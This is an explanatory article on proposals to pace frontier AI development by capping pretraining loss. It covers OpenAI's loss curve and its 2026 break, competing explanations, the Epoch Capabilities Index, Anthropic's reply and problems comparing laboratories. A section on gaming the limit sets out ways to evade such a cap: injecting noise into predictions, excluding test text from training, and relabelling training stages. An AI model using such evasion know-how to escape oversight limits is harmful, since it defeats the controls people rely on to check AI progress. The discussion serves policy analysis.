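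A laboratory can forecast loss before a large run, so it would usually know in advance whether the run was likely to cross a limit on loss. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms and data, while a cap on training compute would let a developer keep improving its models by using the same compute more efficiently. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus made the point about efficiency in a comment that Don't Worry About the Vase reproduces. Tenobrus thought efficiency accounted for much of the recent acceleration in AI research. Tenobrus was unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing, but considered it much better than compute alone.

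OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be. The window from 0.68 to 0.70 is Pachocki's forecast, extrapolated from recent progress, of where new abilities will appear. After critics pointed out problems with comparing laboratories, three OpenAI employees replied that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

### The break in February 2026

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the internal model. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's later range as four to ten times, depending on the fitting method.

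The difference matters for a limit because a model starting from 0.76 would reach the window in about five months at the faster rate but in nearly three years at the slower one.

The loss fell unevenly before the break, which a single trend line doesn't show. Over the three to four years from GPT-3.5 to early 2026, a slope of 0.022 per year gives a total fall of 0.07 to 0.09, about the same as the fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. After GPT-4, the loss stayed nearly flat, apart from GPT-4.5, and then fell quickly in 2026. Part of the 2026 drop brought OpenAI's main models back to a level that GPT-4.5 had reached about a year earlier.

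gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation based on this history. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research and used computing power it had not been able to exploit before, the loss would have dropped suddenly without any change in the underlying pace of research. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly what happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

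Loss may also be falling faster because AI systems now speed up the research itself, in which case the trend could continue. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its test set is small, and newer models have probably trained on more code, which would improve their predictions of code more than their general ability.

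These explanations make different predictions, so more data could separate them.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs after a stall | Old and new models lie on one curve of loss against compute | Training compute of each model |
| Two years of research applied at once | Loss at a given compute drops once, then improves at the old pace | Compute and loss of several later models |
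| AI speeding up research | Loss at a given compute keeps improving faster than before | Compute and loss of several later models |
| More code in the training data | Loss on other kinds of text falls less | Loss on new web pages, books and papers |
| An unrepresentative test set | The break weakens on other code | Loss on a larger and more varied set of code |

Raschka also asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart alone could not distinguish the second explanation from the third, because both predict that the newest models do better than older ones at equal compute. Distinguishing them would require several more models.

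### What a fall in loss is worth

One way to judge the fall of 0.15 from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 is by the extra compute that would have produced it with unchanged methods. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, halving the excess loss (the part above the irreducible loss) takes about 49 times the compute. Nobody outside OpenAI can apply this rule with confidence, because the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code is unknown. The next table uses three invented values for it.

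| Assumed irreducible loss | Extra compute from 0.91 to 0.76 | Extra compute from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times | 6 times |
| 0.65 | 125 times | 290 times |

The true values could also lie outside these ranges, because the Chinchilla curve describes older models on mostly ordinary text. But the table shows that the same fall in loss can correspond to anything from a modest increase in compute to an enormous one. If the irreducible loss is close to the window, entering the window would take far more than repeating the last improvement.

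Converting loss into ability is even harder. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but an equal drop from 0.76 to 0.68 would not necessarily bring the same gain in ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's vertical axis.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains that claims about how fast AI improves need an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each additional degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Each measures something related to ability but not identical to it, and can stretch some parts of the range and compress others.

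METR's factor of seven depends on the choice of scale. If the vertical axis showed perplexity instead of its logarithm, the rate of improvement would have risen about sixfold. If it showed the logarithm of the excess loss, which is proportional to the logarithm of compute under a simple scaling law, the factor would be about ten, assuming an irreducible loss of 0.50. Progress speeds up on all three scales, but the data do not show that models became more capable seven times as fast.

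Developers can use loss to set a limit without knowing whether equal drops in loss bring equal gains in ability, which they would need to know to measure a growth rate. To agree to stop at a loss of 0.70, for example, they need to know only that models above that loss are reliably less dangerous than models below it. Gains from later training threaten this condition more than any other.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

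The main alternative to loss in this debate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of questions. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, notes that the method can place models on one scale even if they have not all been tested on the same benchmarks.

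Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related mathematics index:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models. With a = 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 would get 50%, 73% and 88% right on questions of difficulty 0, and 12%, 27% and 50% on questions of difficulty 2. A model that took only the harder test and scored 50% would therefore rank above one that took only the easier test and scored 73%. Epoch AI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, then rescales the abilities. For the mathematics index, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes the index comparable with the ECI.

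The ECI and OpenAI's loss sped up at different times. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories began to train reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR saw no matching change in trend in the ECI or in its own similar index, the METR Capability Index.

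This complicates treating either number as a measure of general ability. METR researchers proposed a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll describes it, models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example by reasoning for longer before answering. Most benchmarks allow this extra reasoning, so progress in using it can raise the ECI while base loss hardly changes.

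Suppose that better use of output tokens added 15 points to OpenAI's ECI scores in 2025 and better prediction added none, and that in 2026 they added 5 and 10 points respectively. The ECI would rise at the same rate in both years, but the loss would start to fall only in 2026. The explanation works only if one kind of progress slowed as the other sped up. That could happen if a company moved researchers and computing power from one to the other, but otherwise it would be a convenient coincidence.

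Tests with a fixed limit on output tokens would help settle the matter by showing any break in what models can do without longer reasoning. Epoch AI has some weak evidence of this kind about the earlier break. WeirdML, a programming benchmark that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on such restricted conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results for comparison.

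Uncertainty in the ECI could also hide a small break. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. That range spans about five months of progress at the usual frontier rate of 16.6 points a year. A doubling of the rate should still have become visible by the end of 2026, but a smaller change might not have.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's contribution and said that Anthropic was eager to work on shared measures for pacing. Kaplan's aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build better AI systems and people lose the ability to check the process.

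METR reads the new curve as showing that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than at OpenAI. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This fits gw's explanation quite well, since a company with no stall to recover from should show a smaller break. But the two companies used different test data, so their curves can't be used to tell which one has the better base models.

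Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it measures only the first stage of training, and Kaplan argues that a complete system for pacing would have to make up for the weaknesses of loss. At Anthropic, large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability on the ECI and other measures but hardly changed the loss. Kaplan concludes that loss does not capture much of what makes models capable.

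Neither scientist wants to use loss alone, and Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They differ more clearly on where surprising new abilities come from. Pachocki thinks they come mainly from better compression, in which case a limit on loss would catch most of them. But if they come just as often from reinforcement learning, developers could reach dangerous abilities without getting near the limit.

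*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer on AI, gives some support to Kaplan's side. nostalgebraist separates the ECI scores by company and finds that each company sped up only once. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the method roughly doubled the pace of measured progress at both companies, and a limit on loss would not have affected it directly.

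### How much progress a limit would stop

Judging roughly from OpenAI's history, a limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed nearly every other OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2, including the first reasoning models. Those models were far more capable than GPT-4.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the effect with data on open models. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than its training data, adjusted for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a formula of the form

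ECI = constant + (weight × base loss) + (yearly gain × release date)

Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equal base loss (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

If the same holds at the leading laboratories, freezing base loss would roughly halve the rate of progress. Ivanov points out that this could still be worth doing, and might even be the right amount of slowing. But the estimate is based on progress made without a limit on base loss. With a limit, companies would put more money and researchers into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could keep progress above half its previous rate. They could also run out of improvements that the existing base models can support,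 which would lower the rate.

The open models may also have benefited from other companies' pretraining. Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, can improve a model's score without changing its base loss, and it could account for part of the 6.9 points. A limit that covered every developer would eventually remove that source of improvement, because the stronger models would stop improving in pretraining too.

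### Comparing one laboratory with another

A common limit on loss works only if the figures are comparable across labs. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers its loss per token without improving prediction. A model that predicted OpenAI's code exactly as well as the 0.76 model, but split it into only 10% more tokens, would have a loss of 0.69 per token, which is inside the window.

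OpenAI's staff replied that the adjustment is not difficult. They are right about the arithmetic, since measuring loss in bits per byte removes most of the problem. But part of Davidmanheim's complaint is about who has to ask for the adjustment. A company that proposes a rule in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why an unadjusted version would be unfair to them.

The same issue may affect OpenAI's own chart. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers worried that the figures do not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it probably uses fewer tokens for the same code, which raises the loss per token. If it used 5% fewer, a model as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected chart would therefore hide some of the improvement after GPT-4 and could make the flat period look flatter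 than it was. The missing correction would not explain the drop in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Competitors cannot have trained on OpenAI's unpublished test code, which protects the test from contamination, but they also cannot measure their own models on it. OpenAI's models may have an advantage if the test code resembles the company's other code. If AI systems wrote some of the test code, newer models trained on similar output may predict it unusually well.

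Ivanov's results suggest that the choice between code and web text matters little for comparing open models in general. The study measured loss on three mixtures of text, one of web pages, one of code and one of other material. The three losses correlated strongly, and each gave about the same estimate of progress at fixed loss. However, this doesn't show that a small sample of one company's code gives the right shape for that company's curve.

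A neutral organization could avoid most of these problems by testing every laboratory's base models on newly written text and reporting bits per byte. Companies would have to give it access to models they normally keep private. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that useful work can start before that happens, because each company's own trend is informative even if nobody can compare loss levels between companies. Those trends are enough to detect an acceleration, but not to set a single numerical limit for every company.

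### Gaming the limit

A limit would reverse companies' usual incentive to report low losses, and making a model worse at prediction is easy. Ivanov's example is a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it can otherwise be as capable as any model. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI policy researcher, made the same objection in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, arguing that a developer could surely raise perplexity while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about.

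A less obvious trick would be to mix a little noise into the model's predictions. If a developer takes 8% of the probability at every step and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary, the loss rises by about 0.083 nats per token. A model with a true loss of 0.68 would have a measured loss of 0.76. The ranking of tokens by probability would not change, and the developer could subtract the noise before using the model.

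An inspector could detect this version by checking calibration. The altered model would never give a token a probability much above 92%, even where it was right almost every time, and a simple correction would bring the loss back down. Leaving the tested kind of text out of the training data would be harder to detect. The resulting model could be perfectly calibrated and still have a high loss on that text, with little damage to its other abilities. Keeping the test text secret and varied would make this approach more difficult to carry out.

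In reply to Stein-Perlman, Davidmanheim said that pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, as long as nobody sabotages it. Benchmarks are easy to fail deliberately. But a limit on loss might give a company a reason to sabotage it, so loss would still need outside inspection.

A rule would also have to specify when to measure loss. Developers often change the data mixture late in pretraining, and they can do more next-token training after reinforcement learning. A company could measure its model while its loss is just above the limit, declare pretraining finished, and then continue nearly the same training under another name. Applying the limit to every stage of next-token training would prevent this, but it would leave reinforcement learning uncovered.

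Stein-Perlman thinks limiting the capability of individual models is the wrong approach, even with a perfect measure. Researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit was in force, and a company that later abandoned it, or a rival that stole the methods, could use all that progress at once. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available to developers or require a delay before they use new models. Davidmanheim would start by stopping all training until developers agree on rules. Both doubt that a limit on pretraining alone would be enough, and Stein-Perlman adds that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that exceeding a limit is safe.
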